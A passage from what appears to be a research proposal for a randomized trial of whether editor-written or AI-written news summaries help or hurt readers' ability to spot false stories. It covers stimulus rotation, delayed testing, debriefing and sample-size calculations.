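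The researchers would randomly assign each person to read full articles, summaries written by an editor, or summaries written by AI. Half of each group would also see relevance highlighting. Every summary would link to its article, and the app would include a searchable archive of rival newspapers and official records, so a reader who checked could find the truth. The app would record which pages people opened.

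Five of each person's 40 stories would be false, the same share as in Butler and colleagues' most realistic feed. Each story would have a true and a false version, and the researchers would rotate these so that every story was false for one reader in eight. Rotation prevents one group from getting easier fakes. It also means the researchers would not have to match true and false stories on qualities such as plausibility and emotion. When Webster and colleagues tried to match headlines closely on three such qualities, only about a quarter of their set remained usable.

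Seabrooke and colleagues show why it matters to rotate the headline sets used before and after an intervention. An earlier study in India had found that the game Bad News made players much more discerning, but everyone judged the same set of headlines before the game and the same second set after it. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indian participants, varied which set came first, and found no significant improvement.

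Some summaries of true articles would also contain an error, such as an allegation presented as fact. The editor's summaries and the AI summaries would contain the same errors, so the trial could measure over-reliance on each. Participants would wait until the end of the two weeks to rate how likely the claims were to be true, and these ratings would give *d′* and *c* for each group.

A month later, everyone would judge new stories as full articles, without summaries or highlights. People who had read full articles throughout would be the comparison group. The delay matters because effects on judgement can fade. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* found that warnings about fake news helped briefly but that partisan bias later returned. After this test, the researchers would have to tell participants which stories were false.

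The trial would need about 410 people for each kind of text to detect a rise from 60% to 65% in the share of false stories caught, assuming a correlation of 0.1 between one person's answers. If 70% of participants returned for the final test, the trial would need to start with about 1,760 people in total. That should be enough to compare the three kinds of text, but not to show reliably whether highlighting helps more with one than another.

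The drawback of an invented town is that participants can't check claims against their own experience. A nurse from Dunholt could dismiss the hospital claim from what she had seen at work, but participants would have to rely on the archive. A newspaper could instead test real summaries on its own readers, as the Washington Post did with AI answers. It couldn't responsibly plant false stories, so it would have to wait for real mistakes. If 2% of summaries contained a mistake, a reader would have to see about 250 summaries to encounter five.
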